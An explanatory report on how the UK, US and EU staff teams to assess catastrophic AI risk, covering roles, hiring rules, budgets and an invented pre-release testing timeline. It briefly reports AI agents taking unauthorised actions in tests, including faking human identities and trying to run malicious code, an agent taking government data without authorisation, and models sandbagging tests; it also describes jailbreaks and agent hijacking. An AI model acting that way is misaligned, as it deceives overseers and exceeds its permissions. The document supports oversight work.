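# How governments hire for catastrophic AI risk: the roles they need and how the teams are built

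## Why a state needs its own experts on advanced AI

Several national governments and the European Commission now employ people to work out whether advanced AI systems could cause mass harm and to help prevent it. They include machine-learning researchers, security specialists, lawyers and policy officials. The best-known teams date from late 2023 and early 2024, so governments have had about three years to learn whom they need and how to hire them.

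Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an advanced AI system, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, contributes to harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of critical systems. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since the frontier keeps moving, lawmakers need a proxy for it. The EU's AI Act uses computing power, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are whatever makes the model refuse a dangerous request.

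Officials worry mostly about three routes to catastrophe, and in 2026 each of them became government business in a fairly concrete way.

A model could help an untrained person make a chemical or biological weapon. Specialists use the term "uplift" for the help a model gives beyond what its user already knew. In December 2025 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that models were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts with laboratory work that had been out of their reach. In October 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, gained a new chemistry benchmark. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI worked with the centre on 600 chemistry questions whose answers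 could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They also tended to answer even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. A written test can't show whether a novice could carry out the synthesis, so the results are better evidence of weak safeguards than of weapons risk.

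Models can also find and exploit flaws in software, which lets more attackers target power grids, hospitals and banks. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs national security officials to build a classified test of advanced cyber capability, as Mingyan Liu explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Models that pass a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and the government then asks participating developers to hand them over for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners. The government needs people who can write that test and interpret the results.

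The remaining route is loss of control, in which a system does things its operators did not ask for and cannot readily stop. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in its cybersecurity tests, The Indian Express reported. The agents, which are models that act on a computer over many steps with little supervision, ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One created fake online identities to pass as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. The actions failed and the institute stopped them. By October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was promising "robust ways" to contain such incidents and a law to cover loss-of-control risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

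None of these episodes came close to causing mass casualties. Governments need someone with technical expertise to judge how much one can infer from them about the risk of mass casualties.

### The information problem

AI companies hold the training records, internal test results and usage logs, and they know far more about their models than anyone else. But they also earn money when a model ships, so even an honest team with a launch date will tend to interpret ambiguous results favorably. A government without its own experts has no good way to correct for that bias.

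A dispute in June 2026 gives some idea of the stakes. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration and said the technique found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

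That is the company's side, and Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics. The disagreement is over how far the bypass reaches and whether rival models can do the same thing anyway. An official who can rerun the demonstration on several models can answer both questions, probably within days. Without that ability, the official must either take the company's word or shut down a product on suspicion, and a mistake either way is serious. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard across the industry would in effect halt all new frontier releases. Having experts does not guarantee agreement. By Anthropic's account, US government testers had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the dispute still happened.

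A lack of expertise also weakens rules. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the example of MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand its risks, so it was classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The AI Act requires AI models to be sorted into risk classes, and a regulator doing this could make the same error.

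A lack of in-house experts also makes it harder for a state to respond to an incident. In the speech covered by ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan cited a case in Australia earlier in 2026 in which an OpenAI agent had obtained information from a government website without authorisation. A ministry then needs to know what the agent took and whether it is still active. If nobody on the staff can read the logs, the ministry has to ask the agent's developer.

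A government can contract out some of the work of assessing advanced AI, but it still needs officials who can judge the results. Regulators in other fields pass a good deal of work to private auditors and standards bodies, which can pay better than a ministry. Reuel and colleagues see two difficulties with this. Few organisations were equipped to test frontier models when they wrote, and standards bodies rely heavily on contributions from the industry whose obligations they help to define. Auditors invited by developers are also in a weak position because, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* notes, the companies can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations. Liu's proposal avoids much of this by using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not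 depend on developers for income. This seems to be the best version of contracting out, but Liu still leaves the final decision with cleared agency officials, who would have to understand the assessor's report well enough to disagree with it.

Experts also need access to the models they are meant to test. Britain has no major frontier developer, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October Narayan announced that the institute was again evaluating the latest generation. He admitted, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country that depends on other people's technology can't count on keeping such access. Governments therefore need in-house experts to check a company's claims, but for most countries expertise alone is not enough.

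### What governments lacked in 2024, and what they lack now

An early paper by Reuel and colleagues reviewed AI rules and policy documents from the EU, the US and China and found that nobody knew how to meet many of the technical demands in them. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, yet for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed, and it was unclear how far to trust those that did. Both the EU and the US expected developers to report large training runs, but there was no method for verifying from outside that such a run was under way.

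Their evidence about people is weaker. They cite figures that less than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government and more than 65% into the private sector, but those figures come from a 2017 survey, well before the current boom. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence on how prepared governments are.

President Trump has since revoked the Biden-era order that contained the American reporting duty, so the US now depends on voluntary arrangements. By May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see what the models can do without them. UK AISI can now measure how well safeguards resist attack. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from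 minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, although they found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

Most of the evaluations that Reuel and colleagues had in view test models that answer questions, but the systems to be tested now include agents, which take hundreds of steps. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a job as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the flight got booked, so a serious mistake along the way goes unnoticed unless someone reviews the whole sequence of steps. Such review is slow, skilled work, so progress in testing has probably increased the demand for experts. On the supply side, Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) still lists scarce technical talent among the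 long-standing reasons the US government is slow to take up AI, and reports that private-sector job listings are four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related.

### Five tasks that create the need for staff

Reuel and colleagues divide the work into informing priorities, turning them into concrete requirements, and enforcing those requirements. Events since 2024 make a slightly longer list more useful, mainly because this one does not include responding to emergencies.

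- Find out what models can do and how they behave. This means testing them before and after release, inventing new tests as old ones wear out, and following the research. Governments want some tests of their own that no developer has seen, because models learn the widely distributed ones and then score better than they deserve.
- Judge what a finding means. A score of 67% on a chemistry test is a fact about a model. Whether it brings a weapon any closer depends on chemistry, on the people who might try, and on what they could already look up.
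- Advise the ministers and agency heads who decide, early enough to affect the decision and in words that a non-specialist can use.
- Set rules and enforce them: draw the thresholds, say what developers must disclose, check whether they have complied, and act if they have not.
- Respond when something goes wrong, by containing a runaway agent, finding out what happened and helping the people affected.

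How tasks are divided among officials also matters. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both help set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error.

### Three bodies and their legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute does not approve or ban models (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*), and it sees them before release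 only because developers have agreed to show them.

The US centre also dates from November 2023 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, assigned it to test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical ones. The centre cannot block a release. The Commerce Department itself issued the order that took Fable 5 offline, using export-control law.

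The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, dates from early 2024 and is the only one of the three with legal powers over developers. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions. The office also promotes AI in Europe, so not all of its staff work on risk.

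### How governments ordinarily hire

All three bodies belong to civil services whose hiring procedures are much older than AI. Normally, an office writes a job description, assigns the post a grade and advertises it publicly. Candidates submit evidence that they meet published criteria, a panel scores and interviews them, and the office appoints from the top of the ranking. The grade determines pay on a service-wide scale, with limited room to negotiate. The government checks the new official's identity and background before they start, and investigates for much longer if the post involves secrets. The Commission usually recruits permanent officials through a general competition, after which departments choose from a reserve list of successful candidates.

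Reformers designed these steps to stop politicians from giving public jobs to their friends. In Britain, where posts often went to the well connected, the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 called for competitive examinations and promotion on merit. In the United States, the party that won an election gave government jobs to its supporters until Congress passed the Pendleton Act in 1883. Each step prevents a particular abuse. Public advertisement keeps insiders from filling a post before others hear of it, common criteria make it harder to favor a relative, and a fixed pay scale stops managers from rewarding allies with public money. Vetting is meant to identify people whom a creditor or a foreign government could pressure.

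These protections are useful in AI testing. An evaluator may have to report that a popular product is dangerous, or that a minister's fear is baseless, and people will believe the report more readily if the evaluator does not owe the job to the company or the minister. But a competition can take months, salary grades are set without regard to what AI companies pay, and criteria written for career officials tend to favour years of service over a strong record in a field that hardly existed a decade ago. A young researcher who already has an offer from a company has little reason to wait, so governments have also made exceptions to the ordinary competition.

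## The kinds of expertise a state needs

A government that makes exceptions to its hiring rules has to know which people it needs, and the five tasks mostly determine that. To find out what a model can do, a team needs scientists who can design an experiment, engineers who can run it thousands of times, and experts in its subject, such as biology or software. To judge a finding, the team needs someone who has thought hard about who might attack and how. Ministers and regulators need policy staff and lawyers, many of whom will never run a model. In an emergency, the government needs people who can work out what a misbehaving system did. It also needs staff to recruit all these people, secure their computers and keep the work moving.

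Job descriptions are the best public evidence of what the work involves. UK AISI published long adverts through the summer of 2026, and the European Commission published one large call. The US centre describes six teams but had no vacancies in any of them at the end of September. None of the three publishes an account of how staff spend their time, so readers have to infer it from the listed duties.

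### Testing models

Evaluation scientists design experiments to test vague worries about AI models. Suppose officials fear that a model hides its abilities when it detects a test. The scientist works out how the model would behave differently if it were hiding them, builds tasks to reveal the difference, runs them and reads a sample of the transcripts by hand. Scientists probably spend much of the week arguing with colleagues about whether the score means what it seems to mean. They produce a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a written account of the result and its weaknesses. The requirements for scientists in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert include hands-on research with large language models and the ability to spot flawed arguments about safety, but not a PhD. Blog posts count as evidence of good work alongside academic papers.

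Research engineers build the software that runs the tests. Putting the same 600 questions to thirty models is mostly an engineering problem, and testing agents is harder because each one needs a simulated computer to act on. The institute wants engineers who write production-quality Python and have worked with language models at scale. It treats scientist and engineer as two ends of a spectrum and asks applicants which way they lean. Both must be able to supervise AI agents that do part of the work and check their output. A team needs both because scientists alone would spend their time repairing software and report after the model had been released. Engineers also need scientists to help choose the questions, since on their own they would risk producing precise answers to badly chosen ones.

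A state also needs people to evaluate the tests themselves. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the US centre's Applied Systems team checks whether a benchmark measures what it is named for and whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

Specialists in biology and chemistry judge whether a model's answer would work. A language model can write fluent laboratory instructions that are wrong, so somebody has to separate the scientifically meaningful output from the merely plausible. The AI Security Institute included this duty in its advert for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026. The virologist would also help to choose the tasks, write the marking scheme and brief senior officials. The institute asks for a PhD in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, along with a record of assessing biosecurity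 risks. It also wants someone who can reason about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, because an amateur who lacks it can fail even with perfect instructions. Without such a person, a machine-learning team could raise the alarm over a recipe that would never work, or miss the one line that solves the step where novices fail. A companion vacancy, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, covered AI models built for biology, such as those that design proteins.

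Cybersecurity specialists test how well AI models can hack. The cyber team at the UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are replica networks that a model can attack without harming anyone, and "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The team also tests frontier models before release, according to the institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert. A specialist designs the network, watches what the model does in it, and estimates how much a competent defender would have slowed it down. Without these specialists, a team can report that a model solved a puzzle but not whether it could break into a real network, such as a hospital's. Vulnerability researchers fit the post well, as do penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. The institute adds in its *Cyber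 Security researcher* advert that hacking skill is a common bottleneck in other dangerous scenarios, including biological and chemical ones.

Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues what its developers intended. UK AISI's Model Transparency team, for instance, looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and compares how much of their reasoning different companies' systems reveal. Some of the team's methods examine a model's internal computations directly instead of relying on its answers. Before a company decides to deploy a model, the team's staff may also review the safety case, which is the developer's structured written argument that the model is safe enough to release.

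Safeguards researchers spend much of their time trying to get a model to do things it should refuse, then report how long that took and what would have stopped them. The US centre's Agent Security team does related work on agent hijacking, where instructions hidden in a web page or file take over an agent. If nobody does either kind of work, other test results become doubtful, because a low score on a biology test could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it detected the test and underperformed.

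### Security and computing power

A government that tests unreleased models becomes a target because its servers hold private access to those models, tests that lose their value if they leak, and results that a criminal could use as a guide. A developer whose model leaked from a government server would probably not share the next one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert describes a job building safe defaults into the platform so that researchers don't have to think about them. In practice this means isolating test environments, controlling passwords and keys, checking that nobody has tampered with the software, and preparing for a breach. The isolation has to contain the agents under test as well as keep attackers out, since agents the institute was testing in August tried to run malicious code on a live website. The institute does not insist on a career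 in security and would take a strong software engineer with good instincts for it.

Infrastructure engineers work alongside researchers. The AI Security Institute has sought senior Python engineers to build the agent systems, evaluation software and cloud platform that its chemistry and biology researchers use.

Hardware and compute experts know the chips and data centres that models run on. Of the three employers, only the European Commission asks for them by name. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) includes a profile for "AI Infrastructure Specialists", who understand accelerators (chips made for AI), the systems that train and run models, and the hardware supply chain.

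The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations gives the EU a particular reason to hire compute experts. An analyst can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for thirty days, would perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. At 35% of capacity, the total would be about 0.91 × 10^25, which is below it. A modest disagreement about efficiency can therefore decide whether a model exceeds the threshold, and a regulator without a compute expert would have to accept the developer's calculation. Chip designers, data-centre engineers and analysts who have followed the semiconductor trade have the right background.

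### Judging findings and investigating incidents

Threat modellers write out the chain of steps between a capability and a disaster, and assess which steps a model would really help with. Testers use this work to decide what to test, and officials use it to decide what score should worry them. Without threat modellers, a team tends to measure whatever is easy to measure. The AI Security Institute's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advert describes threat modelling for agents, done with national security colleagues, who know more than most academics about what attackers have tried. People come to this work from intelligence analysis, security studies or safety engineering.

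Forecasters estimate what models will be able to do in a year or two. Governments need these estimates because hiring takes months and legislation takes longer, so a response designed for today's models will arrive late. The EU AI Office's call has a profile for foresight and quantitative analysis, covering scenario work, trends in capability and adoption, and the economics of AI. The UK AI Security Institute has had a Strategic Awareness team that tracks developments and writes scenarios, and its *Technical Engagement Lead* post existed to get that team's conclusions to the officials who make decisions. These forecasts are hard to check, and the useful ones give numbers and dates that somebody can score later.

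Incident investigators read the logs after something has gone wrong. They establish what the system did and in what order, whether copies are still running, and whether the cause was an attacker, a flaw in the model or a careless setup. The job combines digital forensics with machine learning, and the three employers cover it less well than any other role. The closest British match is the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* notice on agent controls and forensics, which seeks people with ideas about systems more than a year away and is not a vacancy. The EU's investigators look for breaches of the AI Act rather than ways to stop a runaway agent immediately. After the incidents of 2026, this looks like the role governments should fill next, because until they do, developers will usually end up investigating themselves.

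### Lawyers, policy staff and diplomats

Enforcement lawyers turn a technical finding into a case that would survive a challenge. Without them, an office with excellent scientists might correctly identify a dangerous model but lose in court because it had asked for documents in the wrong way. At the European Commission, legal officers will work in case teams with scientists, investigate possible breaches, and help write the guidelines and codes that explain the law. The Commission asks for a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. The experience must be in EU digital law, competition law or product safety, and must include hands-on compliance work or investigations. Paralegals keep the case files, track deadlines and do the first sorting of evidence.

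Policy staff turn findings into options. A forty-page technical report may conclude that a model "may provide meaningful assistance", but a minister needs to know whether to ask the company to wait, pay for more tests, warn the health service or do nothing, and what each choice would cost. Some policy staff work alongside researchers. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* post, for example, was in a team that studies how AI systems influence what people believe and do. The institute's *Strategy Lead* vacancy was also listed as a policy job. Career civil servants suit these posts if they can interpret a confidence interval. When nobody does this work, the evidence tends to reach the minister after the decision, or in a form that could justify any decision. Senior advisers closer to a president or prime minister do a related but distinct job.

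Diplomats obtain access and share results. None of the three bodies advertised for one, presumably because foreign ministries supply them. The closest equivalent is the US centre's Partnerships team, which manages agreements with AI companies and universities and, with other parts of NIST, deals with the international bodies that write technical standards. Britain's trouble getting access to new American models in September 2026, which no scientist could have solved, suggests why the role matters.

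### Programme managers and recruiters

A programme manager decides what a team does first and what it drops. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* advert, the job is to turn "we should probably look into X" into a research plan with milestones, notice when work is stuck, and recommend stopping what isn't succeeding. The manager also handles joint technical work with the defence ministry, its laboratory Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency. The institute wants someone who has run open-ended research programmes and understands frontier AI well enough to challenge the researchers. The work of the EU's operations specialists is closer to case administration. They sort incoming messages from companies, prepare briefings, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines, so that the regulator can keep track of what it has asked of each company and enforce it.

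Technical recruiters find candidates and help to judge them. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the Institute for Law & AI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on interviews with US officials and outside experts. It concludes that government hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI specialists quickly. Personnel staff may not be able to tell one narrow specialism from another, or know where such specialists work. Some respected independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, and screening for advanced degrees or long résumés will remove them before any expert sees their names. UK AISI has its own recruiters, as its *Talent Partner* (2025) advert indicates.

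### The Typology of AI Security Talent

*Building AI Surge Capacity* also contains a detailed classification of technical staff, the Typology of AI Security Talent, which has eight categories. It is meant specifically to help US agencies decide which experts they would need to bring in at short notice during an AI-related national security crisis.

| Category | What the people in it can do | Nearest everyday job |
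|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Understand and control how models behave, for example by interpreting their internal workings or making them unlearn something | Alignment researcher |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test capabilities, attack models to find their weaknesses, trace a harmful output to its cause | Evaluation scientist, incident investigator |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Detect and break up collusion or runaway feedback among several AI agents | None advertised |
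| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watch models as they run, roll them back, shut them down, if need be at the level of the chip | Infrastructure engineer, compute expert |
| Adversarial defence | Remove hidden backdoors and the effects of poisoned training data | Safeguards researcher |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Resist jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads; secure the interfaces through which software reaches a model | Safeguards researcher, security engineer |
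| Data integrity and forensics | Trace where training data came from; find contamination or secrets in it | Incident investigator |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check security controls against official standards, write formal safety cases | Auditor |

The appendix that sets out the detailed skills adds a ninth row for security engineering, which covers data-centre security, access control and the safe storage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This belongs on the list because a state should not ask for a model it cannot protect.

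The Institute for Law & AI study describes seven possible crises, from a stolen model that can design biological agents to a hidden flaw in the software defending a power grid, and lists which of its categories of expertise each would require. Model evaluation appears in all seven and foundational research in six. Four of the categories appear in four crises each, and systems safety in one. Application-layer security and security engineering appear in none, although one crisis starts with a jailbreak and another with the theft of model weights. The categories evidently overlap, so an agency should not use the list to decide how many people of each kind to employ. But the count does support hiring evaluators first, since they would be useful in such a wide range of emergencies.

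The typology's larger gaps come from its scope, which covers only technical AI talent and only crisis response. The study assumes that specialists in biosecurity, chemistry or cyber defence will join from elsewhere. An ordinary government team therefore also needs virologists, chemists, network specialists, threat modellers, forecasters, lawyers, policy staff, diplomats, recruiters and programme managers. The hardware category mostly covers monitoring and shutting down running models, so it also leaves out analysts who can estimate the size of a training run or follow the chip trade.

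The typology includes interactions among several agents as a specialism, but none of the three employers' job descriptions names it. Agents increasingly work in groups, so the typology may be ahead of the employers.

### What the three employers ask for

Set side by side, the job descriptions overlap heavily on testing and diverge on almost everything else.

| Kind of work | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
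|---|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | Frontier Assessment and Applied Systems teams | Research scientists and engineers | AI safety specialists, machine-learning specialists, software engineers |
| Biology and chemistry | Chem/Bio team | Virologist, biological-models scientist | Risk-area specialists |
| Cyber capability | Cyber team | Cyber researchers | Risk-area and AI security specialists |
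| Alignment and safeguards | Agent Security team, in part | Model Transparency team | AI safety specialists |
| Protecting models and systems | Guidelines for secure AI systems | Security engineer | AI security specialists |
| Compute and hardware | None named | None named | AI infrastructure specialists |
| Threat models and forecasts | Frontier Assessment team, in part | Risk modelling and Strategic Awareness teams | Risk-area and foresight specialists |
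| Incident investigation | None named | Expression of interest only | Case teams that look for legal breaches |
| Enforcement law | None named | None named | Legal officers and paralegals |
| Policy and partnerships | Partnerships team | Strategy advisers | Part of several profiles |
| Programme management | None named | Technical programme managers | Project managers, operations specialists |

An organisation may have skills that its careers page doesn't list. Lawyers and personnel staff, for instance, may work elsewhere in NIST or in UK AISI's parent ministry. The three documents also serve different purposes. The American page describes existing teams, the British adverts are for single posts, and the EU call is meant to build a pool of candidates for about 40 contract posts in 2027, if the budget allows.

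Legal powers explain the clearest difference in whom the three bodies hire. The EU AI Office can investigate and fine companies, so two of its four job profiles are for lawyers and paralegals. The other two bodies test models by agreement and do not need people to build legal cases. If the British government passes the law on loss-of-control risks that Narayan has promised, whoever enforces it will need kinds of staff that UK AISI has not been advertising for.

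The US centre's list reflects its home in a measurement agency and its work for the intelligence community. Its Frontier Assessment team compares American and foreign systems and briefs government officials on how each may develop, and its Applied Systems team studies how AI performs in real workplaces. UK AISI puts more into basic research on whether a model's behaviour under test can be trusted, and also counts criminal misuse among its main research areas. The EU call is the broadest, and includes auditors, social scientists who run surveys and experiments on AI's effects on society, and specialists in harmful manipulation, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as public safety.

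### Why dual-domain experts are scarce

A dual-domain expert has deep knowledge of both AI and another risk field, such as biology or cybersecurity. The officials and specialists interviewed for the Institute for Law & AI study stressed that people with world-class knowledge of both are extremely rare and often essential. They are rare largely because each field takes years to learn and researchers get promoted for going deeper into one. Interviewees also blamed government hiring, which tends to look for traditional credentials that poorly fit the available candidates.

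The shortage differs between fields. US agencies have many good cyber specialists but few who also know AI. One interviewee described an acute lack of people who could manage projects combining the two, which requires technical skill, an understanding of how the fields overlap, and project management experience. Another interview, on biology, described a steady loss from government of people who know both biology and AI, though some groups remained at NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories. This evidence is thin because the study gives no headcount, its more specific claims rest on single interviews, and it covers only the United States. But the reports are consistent with the broad requirements that UK AISI and the EU AI Office have set.

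A government can pair a biologist with a machine-learning researcher, and in normal times this works reasonably well. But the two first have to learn to understand each other's work, which the interviewees thought usually takes far longer than a crisis lasts. Until then, the biologist may not realise that a small change in the prompt can transform a model's answer, and the researcher may not realise that the published method leaves out the hard part of an experiment. Their joint conclusion can therefore be wrong even when each is right within their own field.

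UK AISI requires its virologist to understand frontier AI well enough to debate how to design a test and what good evidence looks like, but not to be a machine-learning researcher. Its chemistry and biology team puts virologists and bacteriologists alongside engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists, so they can develop a shared vocabulary before anyone urgently needs it. This seems to be the most practical course for a government that cannot find enough people expert in both AI and a relevant science, although the institute has published no comparison that would show how well it works.

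### Three weeks before a release

The following example is invented, and no government publishes a real timetable of this kind. A company offers a new model to a testing body that has no power to block its release, such as UK AISI, three weeks before the planned release date. The company supplies the version meant for the public and another with weakened safeguards.

- Day 1, a Monday. Partnerships staff and a lawyer settle who may see the results. A security engineer opens an isolated environment for the model. The programme manager, who has time for perhaps half of the usual tests, decides which to run first and puts biology near the top.
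- Days 2 and 3. Research engineers run the automated tests on the version with weakened safeguards. An evaluation scientist notices that it does much better than its predecessor at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On the strength of that, the head of testing moves two people from other work to biology.
- Days 4 and 5. The virologist reads the transcripts without knowing which model wrote which. Most of the answers are textbook material, but several deal correctly with a step that usually defeats beginners. That is enough for the head of the institute to give the company and a few senior officials a provisional warning on Friday evening instead of waiting for the final report.
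- Days 6 to 9. The engineers leave longer tests running over the weekend, with better prompts and more tools. Alignment researchers look for signs that the model recognised the tests and held back, in which case the true capability is higher. Safeguards researchers attack the public version. They get through after nine hours, so officials now have to treat the capability as one that a determined user could reach.
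- Day 10. A threat modeller works out whether the help removes a real obstacle or eases a step that was never hard. A forecaster estimates when freely downloadable models will catch up. If the answer is four months, then delaying this release buys about four months, and officials have to decide whether that is worth asking for.
- Days 11 and 12. Colleagues in defence and public health add what they know about possible attackers. A policy adviser writes two pages with three options: raise no objection, ask the company to block a list of biological topics, or ask it to postpone. A lawyer confirms that the government can only ask. The minister chooses the middle option.
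- Days 15 to 18. The company adds the new safeguards, and the testers attack them again. This time they fail to get through in four days, which is encouraging without being proof. Diplomats pass a summary to allied governments that are about to receive the same model.
- Day 19, a Friday. The institute sends its final report, including what it could not find out. The company decides whether to release on Monday. If it does, incident investigators and the health agency keep a list of warning signs to watch for.

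In Brussels, the legal officers would be involved earlier, because the wording of the Commission's request for documents in the first week could determine whether it can act in the third week. In Washington, the centre itself would have to rely on persuasion, but the Commerce Department could use export controls, as it did with Fable 5.

Three weeks is too short to gather some of the evidence everyone would like. A proper uplift study compares novices who have the model with novices who do not, and that laboratory work can take months. The minister therefore decides from written answers and the judgement of very few people. The virologist's reading on days 4 and 5 is the hardest part to replace. If the team's only virologist is on leave, the programme manager must borrow one from another agency, and someone who has never read a model's transcripts could easily use up the days the company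 needed to fix the problem.

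## How existing government teams are organised and what they have produced

A team's size mostly determines whether it can spare its only virologist for a week. The three main bodies differ several-fold in staff and even more in funding.

| | UK AISI | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Above 100, exact total unclear (2026) | Slightly over 20 (2025, unofficial) | Over 140 (June 2026) |
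| Technical staff | Over 100 (July 2026) | No clear figure | Most of the AI safety unit (June 2026) |
| Staff on catastrophic risk | Most technical staff, no official count (2026) | No official count | Over 40 in the AI safety unit (June 2026) |
| Annual budget | £66 million, about $88 million (June 2026) | $10 million (fiscal 2026), about $15 million with a loan (July 2026) | No clear public figure |
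| Parent body | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Access to models | Voluntary; restored in October 2026 after an interruption | Voluntary agreements, before and after release (March 2026) | Compulsory on request (since August 2026) |
| Powers over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions |

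The British headcount is the best supported. The science department (DSIT, 2026), which housed the AI Security Institute until it moved to the Cabinet Office in July, reported that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article in The Indian Express from May 2026, gave a total of roughly 100 employees. That looks too low because the institute also has policy and operations staff, so the reporter may have counted only technical staff. In October, the institute still described itself as part of the science department.

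The evidence for the American figure is weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times the US centre's staff. The centre therefore had at most 33 people if the British institute had about 100, and at most 50 if it had 150. This is consistent with a team in the twenties but doesn't confirm it, and the centre has lost people since.

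For the EU, 40 staff is a fairer figure to compare than the AI Office's total of 140, because much of the office promotes AI or works on other parts of the law. Both figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. None of the three bodies sorts its staff by the scale of harm they work on, so the row on catastrophic risk is approximate.

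### Two budget ratios that are both right

Press reports give two quite different ratios between the British and American budgets, mostly because the reporters counted different things in the American budget.

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. These figures give a ratio of 8.8, which is close enough given rounding and a changing exchange rate. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre is spreading over two years. That brings the US total to $15 million and makes the British budget 5.9 times as large, hence Transformer's "almost six times".

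The smaller American figure is the better guide to what the centre can rely on, because loans are temporary. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. Its budget has stayed flat while models have become harder to test. The $55 million figure on a vendor's blog is unverified and matches none of these accounts.

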